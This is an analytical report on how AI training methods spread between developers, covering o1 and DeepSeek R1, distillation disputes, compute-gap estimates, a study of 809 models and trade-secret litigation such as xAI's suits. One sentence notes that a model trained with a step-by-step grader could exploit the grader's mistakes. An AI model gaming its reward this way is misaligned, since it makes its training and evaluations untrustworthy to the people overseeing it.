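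OpenAI didn't publish the details of how it trained o1. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains only that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought. But it includes two graphs, one showing accuracy on AIME rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and the other showing it rising with more time to think. These were valuable to rivals because they suggested that spending more on the method would produce a better model.

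OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of the reasons, but it published several complete examples that showed how o1 worked through difficult problems. In October 2024, three of the researchers discussed o1 in a public talk for OpenAI's online forum. One was Hongyu Ren, whom Meta hired the following year.

The announcement of o1 showed rivals that the approach could work, which removed much of the uncertainty OpenAI had faced. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that it followed years of research, much of it unsuccessful. His colleague Hunter Lightman admitted being less convinced at the start.

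Rivals heard rumours about Q* for ten months without releasing anything comparable, but six of them released reasoning models within six months of o1. This suggests that seeing o1 work influenced them more than the rumours had. The comparison isn't conclusive, because base models also improved in 2024 and some rivals may already have been close to a similar model, as OpenAI staff reportedly assumed.

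Some public information was also misleading. In 2023 OpenAI had published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, about training a second model to grade each step of a solution, and many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on step-by-step grading or on a search through many possible lines of reasoning. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading but gave it up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the grader's mistakes. Moonshot trained its model without either technique. The two companies published their reports on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's, though both drew on the same earlier papers and their researchers may have talked.

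DeepSeek also had a head start. Its researchers had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. By the end of the year, they also had experience using it and a strong base model. o1 may have mainly given DeepSeek a reason to run a familiar method for much longer on a much larger model.

Interconnects concluded from R1 that new recipes rarely protect a company for long, because a proof of concept or a leak usually spreads the knowledge. This holds for the basic loop but is less clear for problem sets and infrastructure, which each developer still had to build.

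### Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI made a similar claim to the Financial Times. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, instead thought DeepSeek had combined new ideas with other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

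Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders can't usually see these probabilities, so they collect the larger model's written answers and train on those. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on the roughly 800,000 selected answers from R1's own training, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. When they instead put Alibaba's base model through more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0%. DeepSeek released R1's weights and allowed others to train on its outputs, so any developer could then distill R1 in the same way.

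DeepSeek could not easily have done this with o1, because OpenAI hid the raw reasoning. To some extent, it did use answers from earlier OpenAI models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many such answers, but say that they didn't add them on purpose. To test whether reinforcement learning needed o1's reasoning, they also applied it to a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1's release. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without any text from o1, but it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did with V3-Base, and 22.3% is far below R1's score.

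Two outside researchers found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it is as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face can't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, but points out that other laboratories have since obtained strong results with reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI has not published evidence that would settle the question.

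### Where DeepSeek's researchers had worked

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers, including the one on R1. The Hoover Institution's full version of the study reports that more than half never left China to study or work. Only 24% had any tie to an American institution, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States. That leaves roughly 20 people who had spent longer there.

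In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart published an update with the Hoover Institution that covers 356 authors across seven papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them had spent their whole careers in China. Eighty authors had some American affiliation. They were the most cited group, so they may have contributed more than their share of the authors would imply.

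Neither study counts jobs at American AI developers separately. An affiliation could be a doctorate, a visiting year or an internship, and most of these would teach general research skills rather than a rival's secrets. The figures could also omit someone who published nothing while at a secretive company. But to bring o1's method to DeepSeek, a researcher would have had to work on it at OpenAI and then move to China within about a year. DeepSeek received so much attention in 2025 that journalists would probably have found such a person.

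*DeepSeek-R1*, the company's own account, credits DeepSeek staff: Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewarding only the final result leads to long chains of reasoning, and Zhibin Gou with suggesting the unusually high value of ε. DeepSeek has an interest in presenting its work as original, but GRPO was public before o1 came out.

### Moves between American developers

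American rivals had staff who knew OpenAI's earlier research on reasoning. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 and John Schulman in August, a month before o1 came out. Both had co-written the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. If Anthropic rebuilt the method in two weeks, Leike and Schulman may have helped, though nobody has shown that either worked on o1 or passed anything on. Anthropic had also used reinforcement learning on language models since its first year.

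Google's own research helps explain why it followed o1 quickly. DeepMind had worked on reinforcement learning for a decade, and in August 2024 a team that included some of its researchers showed that a small model given extra time on a problem can sometimes beat one 14 times larger.

Meta released a reasoning model almost 15 months after the report on R1, and hired several of OpenAI's specialists in the meantime. This suggests that a published method may not be enough on its own, although Meta was also rebuilding its pretraining, which probably explains some of the delay.

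A recruit who knew OpenAI's method in early 2024 could have given a rival a lead of several months. By February 2025 the basic idea would have given a new employer almost no advantage, but such a recruit could still offer experience of making it work.

### Whether a developer with less compute can keep up

R1 also raised the question of whether a company can make up for a shortage of chips with knowledge from its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The figure for R1 is fairly solid, because training its base model, V3-Base, with 37 billion weights used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure for o1 is speculative, because Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. Even if the tenfold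 ratio is right, it reflects DeepSeek's efficient base model as well as its use of OpenAI's idea. In UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, the policy analyst Wendy Chang says that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks weren't new, but that combining them successfully was a remarkable feat.

The Epoch AI essay examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling. A gap this large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An approach narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more, because the gap remains tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

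Epoch AI expects richer companies to be at least as good at inventing as poorer ones. They can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger models.

Its main example of copying, apart from reasoning models, is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. A small academic team built a similar protein-prediction system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the details, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. On a standard measure of how closely a prediction matches the true shape, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half as much as DeepMind. In both cases, an outline was enough to reproduce most of the original system's performance, but DeepSeek came closer to o1 than RoseTTAFold did to AlphaFold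 2, perhaps because the method behind o1 has fewer parts.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved ahead. It would usually also have to work out which details mattered. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even if they copy. Rich companies can also copy poor ones, especially those that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by technologically similar companies raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%.

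The point about training time is the strongest. The market-value figure is weak evidence about compute, as the essay concedes, and experiment budgets don't show how much more MiniMax and Zhipu AI would have had to spend without copying. A company that is behind has more to learn, though knowledge flows both ways.

Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more, perhaps reducing the compute needed several-fold. By its count, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of data to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens. But small models lose some of the larger model's abilities, distilled models may do well only on the tasks their makers chose, and leading developers can keep their best models private. A company that distils will probably still need its own reinforcement learning for its models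 to do well on a wide range of tasks.

Epoch AI concludes that all three approaches together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage, but it says the evidence is limited and another breakthrough like reasoning models could change that conclusion. Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leading model on Artificial Analysis' index. The score doesn't show how much of that result came from Moonshot's own research, from published methods or, if Anthropic is right, from Claude.

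## How much a developer's private methods are worth: a study of 809 models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a leading developer's private methods could soon be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. If so, a researcher who changed employer might bring something more valuable than a new data centre. But a statistical study published in February 2026 found that private methods help developers build small, cheap models, while compute explains most of what the best models can do. The gaps between developers have not widened as Aschenbrenner expected, but the study's data on the largest models are too weak to establish how much developers' private methods are worth.

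### The case for valuable secrets

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years ahead has a tenfold advantage over a rival with the same chips, and one four years ahead has a hundredfold advantage. He expected American developers to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets.

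He also thought that a rival without certain methods could not make up for them by buying more chips. Developers were running out of new text to train on, which he called the data wall, and he expected them to get past it with new techniques such as reinforcement learning and training data written by models.

He argued that the gaps between developers were small in 2024 because, until a couple of years earlier, researchers had published almost everything and companies with similar budgets built similar models. The leading developers had since stopped publishing, he said, and nearly all important progress was happening inside them. He therefore forecast "far more divergence ahead" between developers, between countries, and between private and open models.

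This forecast depended on the secrets staying secret, and Aschenbrenner thought they were leaking badly. *Situational Awareness* describes thousands of people with access to the most important ideas, almost no background checks or compartmentalisation, and loose talk at parties in San Francisco. A Chinese developer could offer $100 million to anyone who knew the secrets. Friends had told Aschenbrenner that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper offering senior jobs. He guessed that US export controls tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, and complained that American companies were leaking methods worth just as much.

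Amodei has said that simple secrets soon become common knowledge. Aschenbrenner's best reply is to compare AI developers with quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which trade using mathematical models of the markets. Several people at such firms told him that they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets and stay ahead. A secret can therefore be easy to explain and still not leak. He estimated that only dozens of people at a developer need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough to vet and monitor.

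The comparison is imperfect because a trading firm can keep its models to itself, while an AI developer sells access to its models, and rivals can study them. Rivals can also learn a lot just from seeing that something works, as they did with OpenAI's o1. Aschenbrenner also lists "SF-gossip" among his sources, which supports his point that people in San Francisco talked too freely but is poor evidence of how much the secrets were worth.

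### Whether developers have pulled apart

More than two years later, the leading developers are close together. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was o1's, which lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

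The July scores from Artificial Analysis (2026) are similar, with the top three developers within three points of each other. Gaps were larger further down the ranking. In September, the best DeepSeek model scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' index, 17 points behind the leaders.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, while Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023.

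Open models have also stayed within a few months of private ones. Dborin (*Prediction*, June 2026) drew a trend line through the results on one index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had hardly changed. On 3 December, Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) measured a gap of 93 days. The lag is longer in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

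| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open behind private models, October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| The same, average of 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| The same, cybersecurity only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
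| Two open models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | Raschka |

Aschenbrenner's own figures can be used to convert these lags roughly into compute. He thought better algorithms and growing compute contributed about equally to progress. If each adds half an order of magnitude a year, together they are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every year. A four-month lag is then equivalent to a factor of 10^(4/12), or 2.2, in compute, and a seven-month lag to a factor of 3.8. These factors include any difference in chips as well as in methods. A tenfold advantage in methods alone would put a rival with equal compute a full year behind. Chinese developers were once 14 months behind, but none of the average lags is close to a year.

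The true gaps may be somewhat larger. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the benchmarks, and leading developers may keep their best models private. The gap between open and private models also grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Even so, the gaps are far smaller than the divergence Aschenbrenner predicted.

But the gaps could be small even if secrets are valuable. Aschenbrenner predicted that developers would diverge if secrets did not leak, but they may have leaked. A forum post, *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, asks whether developers are so evenly matched because staff have left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and spread their "secret sauce" across the industry. Rivals could also have found the same methods themselves or read about them. To tell how much methods matter, researchers need to separate the effect of methods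 from the effect of compute.

### Separating methods from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a developer's private methods are worth, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute C in the usual way, from the numbers of weights and tokens. If two models appeared at the same time and used the same compute, but one scored higher, its developer may have had better methods.

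The team fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ(t) + ν(j) + ε

- y is the model's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds. It is 0 at a score of 50%, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where models find it harder to gain each extra point.
- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
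- β is the amount that each tenfold rise in compute adds to the log-odds. The estimate is 0.789.
- δ(t) is shared progress, the average improvement since the first of three release periods among models with the same compute.
- ν(j) is the average advantage of developer j over small developers. This is the "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever the other terms don't explain about a particular model.

For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, the shared term is 0.692. A model from the first period that scores 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding 0.692 raises its odds to e^0.692, or about 2 to 1, which is a score of about 67%. A model that starts at 90% gains much less, rising to about 95%.

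Dividing this gain by β and raising 10 to the result gives a compute factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of an average model from the last period. The same calculation turns each developer's term into a compute factor.

### Differences between developers and within them

The team estimated separate terms for ten major developers. Their published coefficients give these factors:

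| Developer | Compute factor relative to small developers | Clearly above 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | Marginally |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

Several of these factors are within Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100, but the highest are for Nvidia and Microsoft, which were not the developers whose secrets worried him. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are extremely uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for OpenAI runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, so its methods could have been much worse than a small developer's or hundreds of times better. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, the highest factor is less than three times the lowest, so the study gives no good evidence that any of these five had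 methods the others lacked. xAI has the highest estimate of the five, although it was founded only in 2023. Recruits who brought good methods with them could explain this, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they did.

Besides secrets, the developer term used by Mertens and colleagues covers high-quality datasets, engineering skill and "teacher models", the larger models from which a developer distills smaller ones. This makes developers that distill look more efficient than they are. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then training the result to imitate the original. The study gives Minitron's compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, which is enough to train a model with 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens. That figure evidently leaves out the compute Nvidia used to train the larger model. A recruit from Nvidia could explain the technique to a new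 employer but could not bring the larger model.

The comparison group is another problem. Of the 809 models, 770 are based on 211 underlying models, and 122 come from the ten major developers. Many of the small developers therefore probably adapted a model that someone else had trained, in some cases one of the ten major developers. If so, these small developers were already benefiting from the methods the study compares them against.

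Compute efficiency varied about as much within companies as between them. After allowing for compute and release period, the team ranked the major developers' models by how efficient each was relative to its developer's other models. A model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th. If the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score about 78% with the same compute. Meta's reported tenfold reduction in compute between Llama 4 and Muse Spark is well within this range. The spread overstates differences in skill because it includes data errors and differences in what each model was for. Still, it suggests that a recruit's value may depend as much on which models they worked on as on which company they came from.

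The team also used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. This method adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer about 14% and shared progress roughly 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

### How much compute explains at the frontier

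Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. They also compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and compared two small models with similar scores.

| Change in log-odds due to | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
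| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By the team's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, more than enough to explain all of its improvement over the older model, so OpenAI's methods added little. The team concludes that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. This is close to Epoch AI's view that copying can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

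The results were different for small models. Minitron matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and private and shared methods contributed about equally. With small developers included, the compute saving was nearly 8,000-fold. If these results are right, a rival that learns a developer's methods mainly gains the ability to sell good models more cheaply, which can be worth a lot of money even if it brings the rival no closer to the frontier.

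But the frontier result depends on a guess. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, as they did for other large private models. That estimate implies OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times what Epoch AI guesses it used for o1. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, so it may well have used far more compute than o1, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. If the estimate is ten times too high, 0.8 of the 2.9 points credited to compute should be credited to better methods instead.

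The team acknowledged this uncertainty and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek's V3, which scored 73.2%. That is an improvement of about 1.8 in log-odds over Llama 2, and the team attributed 1.5 of it to compute. But this check appears to contain an error. The study puts V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which counts all 671 billion of its weights for every token. V3 uses only 37 billion per token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth as much. With that figure and the same value of β, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8, and methods explain most of the rest. Using only some of the weights for each token is itself a way to save compute, and the study's count leaves out that saving. This may also be why DeepSeek comes last among the ten developers.

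Compute also seems to matter less among larger models. When the team looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold rise in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, the extra compute explains 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. If the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is also ten times too high, the extra compute explains 1.3 points, or about half. These calculations are rough, and errors in the compute figures would make the effect of compute look smaller than it is. Compute was probably still the largest reason for GPT-4.5's score, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 80% to 90%.

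### What happens to a secret that spreads

The study can't show how much knowledge moved between developers, because a secret method looks like shared progress once it has spread. Suppose that in 2023 one developer finds a method that cuts its compute needs by two-thirds, and by late 2024 recruits have taken it to all its rivals. In the last period, the first developer no longer has an advantage, and every developer is three times as efficient as before. The equation would attribute most of this gain to shared progress, although the method began as one company's secret.

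Staff who changed employer could therefore account for part of the 7.5-fold shared gain. This is an inference, since Mertens and colleagues had no data on staff, and published papers, open models and independent discovery would affect the equation in the same way. The size of the shared gain also depends heavily on which models the team included. For the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply a factor of 2.2, which could be due to chance. For the larger half of those developers' models, the coefficients imply a factor of about 51. Recruits probably matter most in this last group, because these are the companies that hire from each other, but the estimates are too unstable to show how much of the gain recruits brought.

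The equation probably also makes the opposite error, counting some shared knowledge as private. If engineers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all know a technique because they have worked together or hired from one another, but small developers don't, the equation counts it as an advantage of each large developer. Some of the "secret sauce" may therefore be common knowledge among frontier developers.

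The study also has difficulty detecting new secrets, which are what a rival would most want to learn from a recruit. Its equation has a single term for each developer over the whole two and a half years, so a breakthrough that gives a developer a six-month lead hardly changes that developer's average. Most of the effect goes into the unexplained part of the equation.

The study leaves out reasoning models, the most important breakthrough of the period, because the team had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When the team added back the ten it had excluded, including o1, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next big advance, so these models are the best available test of his claim that a new method could beat a larger budget. He was right that the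 method would matter a great deal, but six other developers had it within six months, so it did not provide a lead of several years.

The results also depend on the test. MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, whereas developers now compete largely on long practical tasks such as programming. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of difficult mathematics, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread among models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Methods may be worth more where developers can concentrate on one skill.

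The data end in March 2025, nine months after Aschenbrenner's essay. He expected developers to diverge over the following couple of years, so the study mostly covers the period before his forecast could come true. A newer version could also use employment records to test whether recruits make a developer more efficient. If a developer improved soon after hiring from a more efficient rival, and developers that hired nobody from that rival did not, the recruits would be a likely cause. But researchers would first need reliable figures for training compute, which the companies that matter most rarely disclose.

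## What contracts and courts stop a leaver from taking

Mertens and colleagues counted a developer's secret methods and its engineers' skill as one advantage. A court has to separate them, because a researcher may use general skill for any employer, but a former employer can sue over a trade secret. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are headquartered, trade secret law is the main legal limit on someone who leaves for a rival. In Britain, where Google DeepMind is headquartered, an employment contract can also stop a researcher from joining a rival for months.

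### What counts as a trade secret

The main US federal law on the subject is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the Act, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people don't know it.
- People who could profit from it can't readily find it out by proper means.

The owner must also prove misappropriation. This means the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality, or disclosed or used it without permission. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the acquisition, disclosure or use was wrongful. The Act allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival that works out a training method itself may use it, however much the first developer spent on it.

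Something an employee has only memorised can still be a trade secret. But employees may keep the general skill and experience they gain in a job, even if the employer paid for all of it. Courts have rarely had to draw this line for AI research, but the general rules suggest how they might treat some examples:

| What the leaver has | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to write and debug reinforcement learning software | General skill | Experienced engineers at many companies have it |
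| An unusual training setting, such as DeepSeek's value for ε | Secret until someone publishes it | A single number can be valuable |
| The knowledge that a certain network design failed in a large run | Possibly a secret | It saves a rival the cost of the same failure |
| A copy of the training code | Secret | The owner can identify the file and trace the copying |

Knowledge that a design failed is the hardest of these to protect. A researcher who has it will avoid the design, and a judge could hardly order them to try it anyway.

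Even an owner with a clear trade secret may struggle to show that a rival used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a US law firm, calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it. The best evidence would be the rival's code and experiment logs, which the owner can usually demand only if its case survives the first stage.

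A ruling in July 2026 may make these cases harder for trade secret owners to win. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the federal appeals court that covers California ordered a new trial in a dispute between two electronics companies. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. Several AI companies often work on the same idea, so an owner may find it difficult to prove that others could not have lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered its secret.

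Developers therefore try to stop secrets from leaving. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises developers to limit each employee's access, watch more closely when valuable staff sell shares or interview elsewhere, and check devices and security logs when someone resigns. It also suggests asking recruits from competitors to certify that they have brought nothing confidential. These steps also help an owner show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

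### Why California voids non-competes

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, mainly for people selling a business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions, saying the law protects open competition and people's right to choose their work. Hines (2026) writes in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* that a Californian employee can lawfully join a direct competitor but can't take proprietary information along.

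Most other American states enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Some also accept an argument called inevitable disclosure, which can have a similar effect without a contract. The former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't do it without using secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument and upheld an order keeping a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. California's courts reject the argument. The federal Act doesn't let a judge block a job just because of what a person knows, and a judge who wants to place restrictions on the job needs evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret.

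A pretraining specialist can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start the same work at Anthropic on Monday. The specialist is not allowed to hand over OpenAI's training recipe, but neither company can easily tell when a detail the specialist remembers affects a decision.

### Non-competes and garden leave in Britain

English courts also treat a restraint of trade as void by default, but they will enforce a non-compete if the employer shows that it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. An employer can more easily defend a restriction of six months than one of twelve, and a restriction on someone who designs training methods than one on someone who maintains the company's website.

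Employers have a reason to want more protection than trade secret law gives them. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a poultry company, started a rival and hired several of its staff. They knew the company's customers, delivery routes and prices. The Court of Appeal distinguished between trade secrets, which former employees must keep, and other confidential information, which employees must protect only while they work for the company. It ruled that the sales information was not a trade secret, so they could use it after they left. With a non-compete, the employer does not have to show afterwards which kind of information a former employee used.

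British employers also use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays at home on full pay until the notice period ends and may not work for anyone else. A non-compete normally starts when the job ends, and the employer need not pay the employee while it lasts. According to Nolan, DeepMind enforces non-competes of six to twelve months on some AI researchers but, as with garden leave, pays their normal salaries while they do no work. Nolan's account is second-hand and omits how many researchers are affected and how often DeepMind waives the restriction.

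A researcher who leaves DeepMind's London office for a Californian company faces two conflicting sets of rules. Under a California law in force since 2024, a non-compete that the state treats as void is unenforceable wherever the employee signed it. An English court doesn't have to follow that law and could still order someone in Britain not to start the new job.

In 2023 the British government proposed capping non-competes at three months, without restricting garden leave, but the cap never became law. The government estimated that about five million employees in Great Britain had non-competes. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on four options: a limit on length, possibly depending on company size; a complete ban; a ban for people paid below a certain salary; or that partial ban combined with a three-month limit for everyone else. AI researchers earn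 far more than any likely salary threshold, so only a limit on length or a complete ban would affect them. If the government left garden leave alone, DeepMind could still keep leavers at home by writing longer notice periods into its contracts.

### xAI's case against a former engineer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes Li as one of its first 20 or so engineers, with access to components across all its technology. He helped to train its Grok models. xAI says that in July 2025 he received about $7 million from selling company shares, and that on the day the last payment arrived he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage of his own. He resigned three days later. By then he had accepted a job at OpenAI.

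xAI alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings with his lawyer present. No trial has tested these allegations. xAI also says that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. It had a strong incentive to give a high estimate, and reasoning models spread so quickly that a lead of years is doubtful.

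On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary order requiring Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's files (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The order also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that the files were gone.

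This restriction resembles a non-compete, which California would not enforce, but it depended on the files and would end when xAI confirmed their deletion. The order did not require Li to wait until he had forgotten what he knew, though it also forbade him to use or disclose xAI's confidential information.

Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). At the hearing, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

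### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of poaching staff to get at xAI's secrets. OpenAI (2025) denied that it had improperly encouraged anyone to leave. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again. xAI had made allegations about eight former employees, but as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports, Lin found nothing in them about what OpenAI itself had done. Even if employees had stolen secrets and then joined OpenAI, this didn't show that the company had encouraged the theft or used the results.

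The second version of the case focused on Li's job interview. xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited Li for his work on reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4, an area where OpenAI was behind, and had asked him to present a past project. His slides allegedly covered the kinds of algorithmic insight a rival would most want: training recipes, problems in post-training, and which methods had worked best.

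Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not let xAI amend it again. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* explains why the new allegations were not enough:

| What xAI alleged | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| OpenAI asked Li to present technical aspects of a past project | Employers routinely ask about past work, and candidates can discuss it without revealing secrets |
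| OpenAI's specialists attended and would have recognised the value of what they heard | xAI did not show how much detail Li gave |
| The first slide was marked "confidential material" | Li may have used the slides only as notes, and the label could have referred to his confidentiality agreement with OpenAI |
| Li refused to answer, in the other case, whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI | Even if he had, OpenAI may not have known that they were secrets |

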